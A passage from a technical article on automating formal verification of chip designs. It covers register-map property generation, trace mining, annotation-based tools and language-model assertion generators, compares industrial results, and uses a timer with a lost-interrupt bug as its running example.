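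write_ctrl |=> (sel == $past(wdata_sel))

// CTRL: the value is stable without a write
!write_ctrl |=> $stable(sel)

// STATUS: writing 1 clears the bit
clear_done |=> !done

// COUNT: only the hardware can change it
!count_en |=> $stable(count)
```

`write_ctrl` and `wdata_sel` are the write signals from the earlier assumption about `sel`. The app generates no reset property for COUNT because the map gives no reset value for it.

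The last property uses `count_en`, a signal that isn't in the map, so an engineer has to define it or the RTL has to provide it. The signal is high whenever the timer's own logic loads or decrements the counter. *Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator*, by Zhang, Olmos and Naik, describes how Infineon's in-house register generator provides such signals. If other hardware can write to a field, the generator gives that field an enable input and a data input. The paper's property generator can therefore check what happens when software writes to the field, when the hardware writes to it and when neither does.

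Marvell's flow uses a different rule for read-only registers. Two reads must return the same value, regardless of any activity between them. This suits a register that holds a version number, but COUNT would fail the check as soon as the timer ran.

### One proof for every address

Most of the properties above check the stored bits directly, which Elaydi and Barandiaran call a back-door check. A front-door check accesses registers only through the bus, as software does, so it also tests the logic that decodes addresses and returns data. The main front-door property is that a register returns the last value software wrote to it.

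Marvell used APB, a simple bus on which each transfer takes a setup cycle and an access cycle. Adapted to the timer, and assuming the bus never inserts waiting cycles, the complete property is:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) ##1 $stable(chk_addr));
assume property (@(posedge clk) ##1 $stable(chk_data));

sequence write_seq;
  (PSEL && !PENABLE && PWRITE && PADDR == chk_addr && PWDATA == chk_data) ##1
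  (PSEL &&  PENABLE && PWRITE && PADDR == chk_addr && PWDATA == chk_data);
endsequence

sequence read_seq;
  (PSEL && !PENABLE && !PWRITE && PADDR == chk_addr) ##1
  (PSEL &&  PENABLE && !PWRITE && PADDR == chk_addr);
endsequence

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  write_seq ##1
  (!(PSEL && PWRITE && PADDR == chk_addr))[*0:$] ##1
  read_seq
  |-> (PRDATA & mask(chk_addr)) == (chk_data & mask(chk_addr)));
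```

The property describes a write to some address, then any number of cycles without another write to that address, then a read from it, which must return the written data. The app builds `mask` from the map so the comparison covers only read/write bits. For CTRL these are the lowest five bits, and the timer's other two registers have none.

`chk_addr` and `chk_data` are not signals in the design. The tool may give them any values at the start, and the two assumptions then hold those values constant. A proof must hold for every choice of values, so it covers all addresses and all data. OpenTitan's assertion guide calls such values symbolic variables and uses one to avoid writing a separate assertion for each input of the interrupt controller.

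The slides for the Marvell talk, also titled *Leveraging Formal to Verify SoC Register Map*, show a slight variation in which the app generates one assertion per register from the same property text and disables each assertion unless `chk_addr` is that register's address. A failure therefore identifies the register concerned.

The tool checks for interference between registers in the middle part of the property, which Elaydi and Barandiaran call gap activity. Suppose the timer's address decoder ignores the bit that distinguishes 0x0 from 0x4. A write to STATUS then also changes CTRL, so a program that writes 1 to clear `done` also sets `en` and starts the timer again. A test that writes CTRL and reads it straight back would pass, but the proof fails because the tool can insert a write to STATUS between the write to CTRL and the read.

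A block with 300 registers has 89,700 ordered pairs in which a write to one register might corrupt another. *Tackling Register Aliasing Verification Challenges in Complex ASIC Design*, by Yan, Wu and Li, describes such aliasing faults as very hard to catch in simulation. Marvell's flow leaves the gap empty by default and lets engineers add activity step by step, but a pass with an empty gap is weak evidence that the block has no aliasing faults.

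Whether the property holds also depends on where the designer corrects an illegal value. The clamp from the section on array checks changes the index as the timer reads its table, so a program that writes 12 to `sel` still reads back 12. If the designer had clamped the value before storing it in the register, the program would read back 9 and the property would fail. Either circuit could be right, but only the first matches a plain "RW" in the map.

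### Clearing `done` as the hardware sets it

The row for `done` gives only the access rule W1C, which doesn't specify what happens when software writes 1 to the bit in the same cycle that the count reaches zero. The app still has to generate a property, and three are plausible. The table shows the result of checking each one on the timer as designed and on the version from the first section that has its branches in the wrong order and loses the interrupt.

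| Generated property | Timer as designed | Version that loses the interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| After software clears `done`, it is 0 | Fails | Passes |
| After the count reaches zero in RUN, `done` is 1 | Passes | Fails |
| After software clears `done` with no simultaneous set, it is 0 | Passes | Passes |

The first property is the most literal translation of the row, but it fails the correct circuit and passes the buggy one. An engineer who trusted it might swap the branches to make the check pass, which would introduce the bug. The third property raises no false alarm but misses the bug. The row doesn't specify which internal event sets the bit or that the hardware has priority, and the app needs both facts to generate the second property.

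For an interrupt, giving the hardware priority seems safer, because at worst software finds `done` still set after clearing it and handles the new event. But OpenTitan's designers gave software priority for a similar "done" interrupt in a cryptographic block. OpenTitan's *Module Definition*, a coverage report that includes source code, shows the cell that stores this interrupt. According to a comment there, "SW wins" when software and hardware try to change the same bit.

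On the timer, that rule would behave like the version with the swapped branches, but it isn't necessarily a bug. A program that always clears the old `done` before restarting the timer never clears the bit at the critical moment, since every countdown lasts at least 100 cycles. With software priority, the chip works if its drivers follow this order, so driver writers need to know about it.

Other generators also need a rule for conflicting updates to a field. PeakRDL-regblock is an open-source program that writes register RTL from SystemRDL. According to its manual, *Field Properties*, if two hardware signals try to set and clear a field in the same cycle, the set takes precedence. This default is reasonable, but it becomes part of the specification for every chip that uses the generator, even if nobody on the project chose it. SystemRDL's `precedence` setting at least gives whoever writes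 the map a place to record a decision.

### Results at Marvell, Cypress and Infineon

Marvell checked five blocks on two buses. Setup took half a day, partly because descriptions of the bus's read and write cycles already existed. Each run took two to three hours for a block with 200 to 300 registers. The engineers found wrong access rules, reset values and addresses, though they don't say how many. They ran the checks before the RTL was final and passed the results to the designers and the documentation writers. One of the paper's two authors worked for Cadence, which supplied the app.

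The most interesting error was that the IP-XACT file gave two registers the same address. A write to that address changed both registers, but a read returned the value of only one. Marvell's earlier tests wrote a value and read it back. They always passed, even when the value came from the wrong register. The app generated a check of each register's reset value, which was 0x00 for one and 0xFF for the other. A read from one address can't return both values after a reset, so one check had to fail. If the reset values had been equal, both checks would have passed.

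Elaydi and Barandiaran concede that ordinary tests could have found the remaining errors if someone had written the right scenarios.

At Cypress, writing and debugging simulation tests for the registers of a 50,000-gate block usually took four to six weeks. Burns and colleagues report that Siemens' app took a few days to set up and less than a day to run. However, the trial behind this comparison covered only ten register fields and took 108 minutes, including 76 for the proofs. At 7.6 minutes per field, proving the 27,105 fields in the block's largest configuration would take 143 days on one processor.

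Burns and colleagues expected black-boxing to make this about 20 times faster, which would still leave about a week of processor time. They estimated that simulation would take somewhat more than 50 hours. Separate proofs can run in parallel and cover more than simulation does, so the app could still be worth the extra computing. But the trial does not show that the app could handle a block of this size in a day.

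The engineers also had to deal with details that didn't fit the app's templates. The app didn't support several unusual ways of accessing registers, including some that wrote to several addresses at once to save time. Each RTL module named its register variables differently. The block's bus had an extra security signal, so the engineers edited the generated checker to hold that signal low. They also assumed that the bus was always ready, switched off the factory test mode and ruled out certain resets after startup.

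Infineon's study, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the DVCon verification conference in 2024, has the most detailed results. The register generator produces the registers and their bus interface from an XML map and 41 options. Adapting the simulation tests to one configuration and fixing the failures took about 20 person-days. With generated properties, the work took 3 person-days, including discussions with designers and documentation.

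Writing the templates took a further 80 person-days, but this only had to be done once. Each configuration saves 17 days, so the templates save time overall from the fifth configuration onward. They are worthwhile for a widely used generator but would make little sense for a single block.

Zhang and colleagues also found eleven new bugs, although the team had already verified the generator by simulation:

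| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrongly connected safety flip-flops | 3 |
| Errors in the specification | 2 |
| Access rules | 2 |
| Reset values of read-only registers | 1 |
| Signals crossing between clocks | 1 |
| RTL that does not compile | 2 |

At most eight of these came from proving generated properties. A separate clock-crossing tool found one, and the two compile errors would have appeared as soon as anyone built those configurations. In one serious access bug, the bus could not report an error when registers ran on several different clocks. On a real automotive project, the simulation tests and the formal method both reached 100 percent functional coverage, so that figure would not have revealed the gaps.

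### Unreliable specifications

Zhang and colleagues say unreliable specifications are one of the main difficulties of register verification, because documents often omit special kinds of access, leaving engineers to work out the right behaviour by trial and error. Two of the eleven bugs in their results were mistakes in the specification, which suggests that the problem remains at Infineon, although they consider it solved there now that designers and verification engineers share one XML format. The shared format ensures that both teams work from the same specification, but not that the specification is correct.

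In *Register Verification*, Kim, Park and colleagues start without a specification. Engineers from Samsung and Mentor Graphics wrote "exploration properties", each of which describes one possible behaviour of a register. The tool proves some and refutes others, and a small program combines the results into what they call the implemented specification. The designer then compares this with the intended behaviour. Any difference is either a bug or something the designer had overlooked.

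For the timer, the exploration could include the properties "after software clears `done`, it is 0" and "after the count reaches zero in RUN, `done` is 1". The tool would refute the first and prove the second, which would show the designer that the hardware has priority. For the version with the swapped branches, the results would be reversed. Either way, the designer has to answer a question that the map left open, which is better than having a generator silently pick a default.

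The designer may accept the list without thinking. *Register Verification* describes a similar habit in ordinary projects with poor specifications, where engineers mask or ignore failures or, at best, adjust the tests until they pass. Kim and colleagues applied their method to three industrial designs.

### One map for both the RTL and the properties

Register maps save the most work when a company generates everything from them. OpenTitan's *Register Tool* describes a program that reads one file in Hjson, a relaxed form of JSON, and can write the RTL, the documentation and the C header files. Infineon generates the RTL and the properties from the same XML file and options. Burns and colleagues recommend generating registers from the specification that the app reads, because this would also standardise the names in the RTL.

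The drawback is that an error in the file reaches both the RTL and the properties. Suppose someone types 1 as the reset value of `en`. If a designer had written the RTL by hand, with the intended value of 0, the reset check would fail and somebody would investigate. If a program generates the RTL from the file, `en` resets to 1, the property requires 1 and the proof passes. The timer then starts counting after every reset, and the generated documentation describes the same behavior.

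Not every error of this kind matters. If someone swaps the addresses of STATUS and COUNT, the hardware, header file and documentation all change together, so newly compiled software works as before, but an old driver with fixed addresses would fail. A wrong reset value for `en` matters because it changes what the timer does before any software runs.

The check can still catch a bug in the RTL generator, such as the one that produced Infineon's wrong reset values in one special configuration. This requires the RTL generator and the assertion generator to be reasonably independent. In OpenTitan, the templates for the RTL and the assertions are in the same directory, which OpenTitan's *Register generator reggen and regtool* documents. If the code that reads the Hjson file misread a reset value, it could pass the same mistake to both the RTL and the assertions.

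### OpenTitan's register assertions

Vendors of commercial apps don't publish their templates, but OpenTitan does. Its *gen_fpv* script generates one assertion module for each bus interface of a block. The template it fills in dates from November 2019, and the copy in lowRISC (2019) includes changes up to June 2021.

The generated module keeps its own copy of what each register should contain. A reset fills the copy with the reset values from the map, and each successful write updates it. Whenever software reads a register, the assertion compares the answer with the copy. For CTRL, with simplified signal names, it would read:

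```systemverilog
(read_response && addr == 'h0) |->
  (error || (data & 'h1f) == (expected_ctrl & 'h1f))
```

This one assertion covers the reset value, writes and stability, because any wrong change shows up at the next read. But because of `error ||`, it also passes if every read of the register returns a bus error, so another check has to rule that out.

The timer would get no other read assertion. The 2021 template skips every register that the hardware can write, including STATUS and COUNT. It also covers only plain read/write fields without a lock, which is a second register that software can use to block further writes. The `done` bit, where the map is least clear, therefore has no generated property.

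Earlier versions did cover write-1-to-clear bits. Chen, in *[fpv] fix fpv csr assert*, reports that nightly runs found most of the register assertions unreachable because they compared the wrong form of the address, so they could only pass vacuously. The same change corrected the write-1-to-clear property, which had ignored that writing 0 leaves the bit unchanged. Chen, in *[fpv/tool] update csr_autogen_tool*, extended that property to registers outside the generated block, but the 2021 template no longer contains it. People write the templates, and a mistake in one affects every block that uses it.

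OpenTitan was still running the assertions in simulation in August 2024. Its *Module Definition* page for the chip's debug module lists three of them, with no failures in about 166 million clock cycles. One covers accesses to addresses outside the map, a check the 2021 template lacked, so someone had kept developing the generator. OpenTitan's assertion guide explains how to run formal proofs but doesn't mention the generated register assertions, and it is unclear whether the project still proves them as well as checking them in simulation.

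## Inferring functional properties from the design

A timer's register map shows how software accesses the timer, but not that the timer should raise an interrupt when the chosen delay ends. Engineers call requirements like this, which describe what a block is for, functional properties. Researchers and vendors have tried to generate them from material a project already has, such as the RTL, recordings of simulation runs and documentation.

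### Why a design cannot fail a property derived from it

If a property follows logically from a design, the design always satisfies it, so checking the design against that property can't reveal a bug. For example, in the version of the timer that loses its interrupt, `done` is always 0 after software clears it. A program could correctly deduce this property from the design, and the proof would pass because of the bug.

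Such properties still expose any change in the behaviour they cover if a designer later rewrites the timer to save gates, and engineers can run them on a second implementation of the same block. However, they also fail when somebody fixes an old bug, as do checks against a connection table extracted from a finished chip. A person reading a true property may also notice a problem, for example when a proof shows that `irq` is never 1 on the chip with `en` tied to 0.

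The alternative is to guess. A program might propose a property because most timers have it, or because it held in every test so far. The design can fail a guess, so a guess can reveal a bug, but it can also be wrong. Here are four properties that a program might propose for the timer, including two from the discussion of register checks:

| Property | Version that loses the interrupt | Timer as designed | Value |
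|---|---|---|---|
| The state code is never 11 | Passes | Passes | True, but misses the bug |
| After software clears `done`, it is 0 | Passes | Fails | Copies the bug |
| After the count reaches zero in RUN, `done` is 1 | Fails | Passes | Reveals the bug |
| The interrupt comes within 500 cycles of the start | Fails | Fails | Wrong for both |

An engineer on a real project has only one version of the timer. If it is the faulty one, the engineer sees two passes and two failures, and can tell the useful failure from the mistaken one only by knowing what the timer is for. One of the passing properties copies a bug from the design, and people have less reason to examine properties that pass.

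### Mining simulation traces

A trace records the value of each signal in every cycle of a simulation. Mining programs search traces for patterns that have no exceptions. GoldMine, a research program from 2010, does this using decision trees and static analysis of the RTL, according to *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (Yan, Zheng and Zhang, 2026).

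For the timer, a decision tree for `done` would split the recorded cycles by the values of the signals that feed `done`, until `done` had the same next value throughout each group. One group would contain the cycles in which the machine is in RUN and the count is zero. This group gives the property `(state == RUN && count == 0) |=> done`, the same assertion an engineer wrote by hand in the first section. A proof tool can then check whether the pattern holds for all inputs or only for those in the tests.

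Mining is less circular than deduction from the code, because the traces also reflect how people normally use the design. Ordinary tests never clear `done` in the critical cycle, so a program would mine this property even from the faulty timer. The proof tool would then refute it with a waveform that shows the bug. But the same tests also support the property "after software clears `done`, it is 0", which the tool would prove on the faulty timer.

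In *Marrying Simulation and Formal Made Easier!*, Li, Rangarajan and colleagues describe using BugScope, a commercial mining tool from Synopsys, on a mobile processor design at Samsung. They ran the tool during simulation, assumed every mined pattern was a real requirement, and checked the patterns in further simulations and then in a proof tool. Two typical patterns were that a credit counter never exceeds 27 and that two signals are never high together. When a pattern failed, an engineer looked at the waveform and decided whether the tests had missed a legal case, an assumption was wrong, or the design had a bug.

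| Unit | Proven | Undecided | Failed: missing tests | Failed: wrong assumptions | Failed: design bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 237 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 531 | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 165 | 375 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

None of the 102 failures was a design bug. The chip had already come back from the factory, so there may have been few bugs left to find. The failures did expose gaps in the tests, about 30 percent of which the team considered important. They also exposed mistakes in the assumptions, some of which could have concealed bugs. On the next generation of the design, where the simulation environment was still changing, one unit alone produced 301 failures. The team examined 37 of them and again found no bug.

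Samsung's engineers also ignored every pattern that related more than two signals, because the results didn't justify the time needed to analyse them. The property that reveals the timer's lost interrupt relates three signals (`state`, `count` and `done`).

Random tests limit which properties a program can mine. Yan and colleagues increased the number of tests for one benchmark circuit from 150 to 6,000, but the tests still reached only about 27 percent of the circuit's branches, and the number of mined properties stopped rising at 35. Their program, NeuroAssertion, uses a proof tool to find inputs that reach the unreached branches, and also mines the resulting traces. A language model then proposes properties for behaviour that is still unchecked.

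If one of these proposals fails, NeuroAssertion repairs it until it holds on the RTL. This makes sense only if the RTL is right. On the faulty timer, the repaired property might be:

```systemverilog
(state == RUN && count == 0 && !clear_done) |=> done
```

The added condition excludes the only case in which the bug appears, so the repaired property no longer detects it.

Mutation coverage, the usual quality measure, is the share of deliberately altered versions of a design, or mutants, that a set of properties can distinguish from the original. On a controller for the I²C serial bus, NeuroAssertion reached 36.2 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for an earlier mining program. But this measure also treats the original as correct. If the original is the faulty timer and a mutant happens to put the branches in the right order, the property that copies the bug fails on the repaired circuit,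 and that failure counts as detecting a mutant.

### Generating properties from interface annotations

AutoSVA, a program from Princeton University, gets a small amount of intent from the designer. Orenes-Vera, Manocha and colleagues (2021), in *AutoSVA*, observe that many hardware modules interact through requests and responses. The designer adds a comment to the RTL that names each pair and the signals involved. Suppose the timer had two more outputs: `idle`, which is high in the IDLE state, and `irq_rise`, which is high in the first cycle of each interrupt. The comment could then be:

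```systemverilog
/*AUTOSVA
countdown: start -in> finish
start_val  = en && idle
finish_val = irq_rise
*/
```

The arrow `-in>` means that the timer receives the request and owes the response. AutoSVA parses the comment, pairs the request with its response, creates helper signals, writes the properties and sets up the proof tool, all in under a second. In simplified form, the timer would get two assertions and a cover point:

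```systemverilog
assert property (start_val |-> s_eventually (finish_val));
assert property (finish_val |-> (start_val || pending > 0));
cover property (pending > 0);
```

The helper `pending` counts starts that have not yet led to an interrupt. The first assertion fails on the version that loses the interrupt, because software can clear `done` in the critical cycle and then leave `en` at 1, so the timer waits in FIN forever. The cover point would also expose the chip with `en` tied to 0.

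However, the first assertion also fails on the correct timer if software starts a second countdown without clearing `done`, because the interrupt is already high and can't rise again. An engineer has to recognise this as a false alarm and add an assumption that software clears `done` first. The comment doesn't include the length of the delay, so a timer that finishes ten cycles early passes.

Other annotations produce additional properties. For example, if a request carries an identifier, the response must carry the same one. When a module sends a request to another module, AutoSVA turns the property about the response into an assumption, because the other module has to supply that response.

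Orenes-Vera and colleagues wrote 110 lines of annotations for seven modules from Ariane, a RISC-V processor core, and OpenPiton, a framework for many-core chips. AutoSVA generated 236 properties from these annotations. For two of the modules, the proof tool proved every property after half an hour of human work.

The tool found two counterexamples in the module that translates memory addresses. In the first, an instruction lookup waited forever because data lookups have priority and kept arriving. The team concluded that this could not happen, since one instruction does not cause that many data lookups, and added an assumption to exclude it. The second was a real bug, in which the module answered a misaligned request twice. The tool found it in less than a second, and Ariane's maintainers confirmed both the bug and the fix. In both cases the tool reported only that a property had failed,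 and the team needed to know the processor to tell which one was a real bug.

AutoSVA also found a deadlock in a network buffer from three lines of annotations, and it reproduced two bugs already known to the maintainers. One cache still produced counterexamples because its assumptions allowed messages the real chip would never send.

### Recognising queues and arbiters

RTLPreCheck's *RTL in. Proven properties out* (2026) describes a commercial program that works without annotations. It reads the RTL and classifies groups of registers by their structure, for instance as a queue or as an arbiter, which decides which of several requesters goes next. It then fills in templates for each type and proves the resulting properties by induction. One arbiter template requires that two requests are never granted at once, and another requires that every requester eventually gets its turn.

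These templates are guesses based on what queues and arbiters usually do. A broken queue can fail them, but so can a correct arbiter with fixed priorities, as the first counterexample in Ariane shows. RTLPreCheck's list of proven properties leaves out every template that fails, although the failures are the results that might reveal a bug.

In April 2026, the vendor ran the program on OpenTitan's primitives, small reusable modules such as counters, queues and arbiters. It analysed 104 modules and proved 2,327 properties, about two thirds of which concern a single cycle. It also produced 136 candidates for an engineer to review, which describe what the designer probably intended. The vendor then compared the output with 81 assertions that OpenTitan's engineers had written by hand:

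| RTLPreCheck's result | Hand-written assertions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion follows from the proven properties | 33 | 41% |
| A candidate has the same signals and goal | 14 | 17% |
| The program flagged a gap | 21 | 26% |
| Proven properties exist for the same signals | 13 | 16% |

The vendor adds these up to "100% coverage visibility", but the program reproduced only the 33 assertions in the first row without help. Flagging a gap shows an engineer where to write a property but does not supply one. Sharing a signal means little, because "`done` is 0 after reset" and "after the count reaches zero in RUN, `done` is 1" share a signal but check different behavior.

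Still, 41 percent is a good result for a program that works only from the code, if the vendor's own comparison is accurate. These primitives are probably the most favourable case, since an arbiter does much the same job on every chip. The result also doesn't show how many bugs the program would find. Measuring that would require running it on versions with known faults.

### Language models

A language model can use what it learned about other designs in training. It might guess from the names `count`, `done` and `irq` alone that the timer should raise an interrupt when `count` reaches zero, even if the code sometimes fails to do so.

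*Using LLMs to Facilitate Formal Verification of RTL* (Orenes-Vera, Martonosi and Wentzlaff, 2023), an early study, gives some support for this. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 only RTL and a set of rules for writing assertions. The model produced a complete and correct set of assertions for a small queue after 23 attempts and about eight hours of refining the rules. The researchers then tried an Ariane module with a bug that AutoSVA's properties had missed. After six batches and 80 assertions, the model wrote one that exposed the bug. It required that a state machine waiting for valid data keep waiting until the data arrived. The assertion failed on the faulty code and passed once the team applied the maintainers' fix.

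The model had therefore done more than translate the code into assertions. But the researchers already knew about the bug and kept generating assertions until one caught it. Someone without that knowledge would have had to recognise the failure caused by the bug among the other failures. The researchers also warn that an assertion may contain the same bug as the RTL, so an engineer has to audit the assertions that pass as well as those that fail.

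Later programs mostly start from written specifications. *ChIRAAG* (2024) feeds simulation error messages back to the language model so that it can correct its assertions, and a person inspects the design if the errors persist. Much of the output of such programs is unusable. Mali and Karfa tried three recent ones on a serial port in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026). The proof tool proved 29 of 249 assertions from the first, 27 of 253 from the second and 107 of 276 from the third, which uses the tool's feedback to revise failed assertions. On two other designs, 22 to 33 percent of the assertions were vacuous.

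Feedback from a proof tool raises the pass rate, but a higher pass rate does not always mean better assertions. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) reports tests of ProofLoop on 192 designs. ProofLoop reads a specification and the RTL and revises failed assertions up to three times. It reached 82 percent "functional correctness", compared with 43 percent when the same model was asked directly. However, this measure is the share of assertions that the proof tool proves on the given RTL, so an assertion that copies a bug counts as correct. Of 101 cases that began with a refuted assertion, ProofLoop fully repaired only 20. That is a weakness if the RTL is right, but if it is wrong, some of the assertions that resist repair may be the ones that expose its bugs.

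Finding injected bugs is a harder test. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the specifications of 83 designs and checked the resulting assertions against 20 faulty versions of each design. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 12 percent of the bugs on average, although more than half of its assertions were true of the correct design. Most true assertions were evidently too weak to catch the bugs. Combining three runs raised the best detection rate to 19 percent. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

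On an I²C controller, *AssertGen* (2025) detected 31 percent of injected bugs, compared with under 2 percent for two earlier methods. *AssertCoder* (2025) discards every assertion that detects no injected bug and prompts the model for new ones that target the undetected bugs.

### What happens when the code is wrong

A few experiments give a language model faulty code on purpose. Mali and Karfa used a 4-bit adder made of four full adders, each of which adds two bits and a carry from the previous position. The correct and faulty formulas for the outgoing carry are:

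```
correct:  (A & B) | (B & Cin) | (A & Cin)
faulty:   (A & B) | ((B & Cin) & (A & Cin))
```

The second half of the faulty formula is true only when `A` and `B` are both 1, which the first half already covers. The formula therefore reduces to `A & B`, and the adder fails to produce a carry when `Cin` and exactly one of `A` and `B` are 1. This affects two of the eight input combinations.

A language model wrote 14 assertions from this code, and the tool could prove only five of them on the correct adder. The other nine may not all copy the fault, since models also write wrong assertions for correct designs. Counting the copies would require checking which of the nine hold on the faulty adder. One small circuit is also too little evidence to estimate how often models copy faults.

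Wu and colleagues tested more realistic designs, and for 12 of them gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with RTL that contained five bugs. On an encryption block and a signal-processing block, the model found more of the bugs than it did with the correct RTL, perhaps because it could locate them from conflicts between the code and the specification. On two larger designs, a processor and a coprocessor, it did much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model followed the faulty code instead of the specification. The benchmark can't confirm this because it first discards every assertion that fails on the correct design, whether the assertion copies a bug or is wrong for another reason.

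None of these experiments measures how often a language model copies faults from the design into the properties it writes. Together with the Ariane bug, they show that a model can sometimes write correct properties from faulty code, but nothing in its output indicates when it has done so.

### The four-eyes principle

Verification engineers apply the four-eyes principle by having someone other than the designer write the properties from the specification instead of the code. If the designer has misread the specification, the second reader will probably not make the same mistake, and the proof will fail.

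A property generator can follow the same rule. *Model-based Generation of Assertions for Pre-silicon Verification* (Devarajegowda, 2021), a thesis written at the chip maker Infineon, generates properties from a model of the specification. It treats the link to the design as a separate problem, because a property needs some details from the RTL. For the timer, the generator needs the status bit's name, `done`, but it must not use the RTL to determine whether setting or clearing the bit takes priority.

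*Spec2Assertion* (2025) keeps its assertions independent of the RTL by generating them before any RTL exists. *FLAG* (Shih, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the rules of communication protocols from their published documents. It fills templates with the protocol's signal names to produce many candidate assertions, such as "if VALID is high and READY is low, DATA stays the same in the next cycle". A SAT solver removes the candidates that contradict the document's timing diagrams, and a language model removes those that do not fit the text. A person still has to pick the diagrams and passages and copy the diagrams into a form the program can read.

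*Verify the Verifier*, by Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), reports the most thorough test on faulty designs. They inserted 564 bugs into four OpenTitan blocks, and the simulation tests failed to detect 241 of them. After removing duplicates, harmless changes, bugs the tests never exercised and cases the tools could not handle, they had 68 left.

Claude Opus 5.5 first read the documentation and a compact record of the simulation, without the RTL, and listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation. It then wrote assertions with access to an excerpt of the RTL. It was instructed to take only signal names and conditions from the excerpt and to take the required behaviour from the documentation, but the excerpt also contained the logic, so the model could have used that too. An assertion counted as a detection only if it failed on the faulty version and passed non-vacuously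 on the original.

| Block | Bugs tested | Bugs detected | Assertions that detected a bug | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | 24 | 15 | 28 | 27 |
| Pattern generator | 16 | 8 | 11 | 31 |
| Serial bus controller | 16 | 14 | 25 | 19 |
| Random number generator | 12 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 68 | 41 | 71 | 86 |

These are good results for bugs that a mature test suite had missed. The model detected 11 of the 68 bugs when it had only the documentation and the RTL's signal declarations. Comparing this result with the full setup somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the simulation record, because the model had about one attempt per bug in the full setup and only one per block in the simpler one.

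The researchers could reject the 86 wrong assertions automatically because they had the original designs. As Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge, a real project has no bug-free version, so an engineer has to judge every failure.

Many of the 86 were also wrong only in the sense that the original RTL fails them. According to OpenTitan's documentation, disabling a channel of the pattern generator is equivalent to resetting its state machine, but in the RTL a disabled channel stays active until its pattern is complete. All 31 wrong assertions for that block follow the documentation on this point. They counted as errors in the experiment because the RTL was assumed to be correct, but a software developer who relied on the documentation would call the RTL's behaviour a bug. OpenTitan's engineers have to decide whether to change the documentation or the RTL.

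## The work people still do

Vendors often claim that formal apps require no knowledge of formal methods. Raheja and colleagues make this claim about Synopsys' apps for automatic checks, connectivity and unreachable code. Siemens wrote in 2020 that automatic formal applications need no specialised skills. In Verification Academy's *How Microsemi Uses Questa Formal Connectivity Check to Improve Quality and Productivity*, Microsemi's engineers say the same about connectivity checking.

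App users don't have to write assertions or choose a proof algorithm, but they still have to set up each run, prepare tables, find out why properties fail, and decide which violations and unfinished proofs to accept. This work takes some knowledge of formal methods and a lot of knowledge about the chip.

Synopsys advises companies to adopt its tools in three steps, from least to most effort:

| Step | Tools |
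|---|---|
| 1 | Unreachable code, connectivity, automatic checks, unknown values, ready-made assertions for standard protocols |
| 2 | Register validation, comparison of two versions of a design, functional safety |
| 3 | Hand-written properties, arithmetic circuits, testbench analysis, power management |

Users don't always find the first step easy. In DeepChip's *And how JasperGold compares to OneSpin in the Formal Apps biz* (2016), a collection of anonymous comments, one engineer reports running Cadence's app for unknown values on every block but struggling to get conclusive proofs "without a lot of effort". The tools may have improved in the ten years since, but Raheja and colleagues still list debugging and complexity among the obstacles to formal verification. They say that engineers who lack support give it up as designs grow more complex, and recommend that each company appoint in-house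 experts.

### Clocks, resets and assumptions

Microsemi used Siemens' connectivity app on a chip with more than 300,000 gates and 530 input and output ports. Before each run, the engineers specified which signals reset the chip, how many cycles to hold them, and how the clocks behave. They also chose blocks to black-box, especially large analogue ones. They describe the setup as easy, and it probably is for people who already know the chip.

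A small mistake at this stage can invalidate the whole run. The timer resets when `rst` is 1, but many blocks reset when their reset signal is 0. If an engineer mistakenly specifies 0 for the timer, the tool holds `rst` at 0 during the supposed reset and at 1 from then on, so the timer stays in reset throughout the analysis. Assertions that begin with `disable iff (rst)` can't fail, and the app reports a clean pass. A cover point on RUN would reveal the mistake, because the tool could never reach that state.

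Some tools can detect clocks and resets automatically, but assumptions are harder to automate because the necessary information is often in a neighbouring block or a software manual. Synopsys' GenFV, a generative AI tool, proposes both properties and assumptions from the RTL and a plain-language description. The engineer can accept, reject or modify the properties. The assumptions need closer review because a wrong one can hide a bug, while a wrong property usually fails and gets noticed.

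### Preparing the tables

In *Effortless, Methodical and Exhaustive Register Verification using what you already have*, Sridhar, Atha and Crutchfield describe a program that prepares the input files for Siemens' register app. The program reads the RTL, the register memory map and other files that the block's designers supply, and writes the register specification, the bus interface specification and the run commands. A second program runs the checks in parallel and combines the results.

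They tried it on a block with 64 registers, which needed 17 separate checks:

| Task | Without the programs | With the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the input files | 68 hours (estimate) | 5 seconds |
| Running the checks | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Result files to read | 17 | 1 |

The 68 hours are an estimate based on four hours per check. They probably overstate the manual work, since an engineer could reuse much of one file for the next. Sridhar and colleagues say the automated flow is 1,200 times faster, but their figures work out to about 800 times in working hours. Neither number includes the time spent writing the programs.

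Even so, the automation is worthwhile for a company that checks many blocks. It converts an existing memory map into the format the app needs, a task that requires care but little judgement.

Connection tables are harder to automate without such a source. One of DeepChip's users found writing them from scratch "sometimes a big challenge", and Microsemi notes that older and third-party blocks often have poor documentation. An engineer may then have to ask the designer what a port is for.

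### Diagnosing failures

Verification engineers spend 47 percent of their time debugging, according to the 2024 industry survey cited in Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*. The figure covers all kinds of verification. An app shows how a property fails, but the same waveform can have several explanations. Suppose the check on the timer's interrupt fails with `test_mode` at 0, `irq` at 1 and `intc_in[5]` at 0:

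| Possible cause | What the engineer should correct |
|---|---|
| The designer swapped the multiplexer's inputs | The RTL |
| The interrupt should go to input 6, as it does in the RTL | The input number in the table |
| The path has two intended flip-flops, but the row gives a delay of 0 | The delay in the table |
| The tool switched a black-boxed test controller to test mode | The setup |

ConnChecker, the program described in the section on wiring, automates part of this search. It sorts failures by whether there is a working path, a blocked path or no path between the two ends. The possible causes it covers include wrong tables and missing assumptions as well as design bugs.

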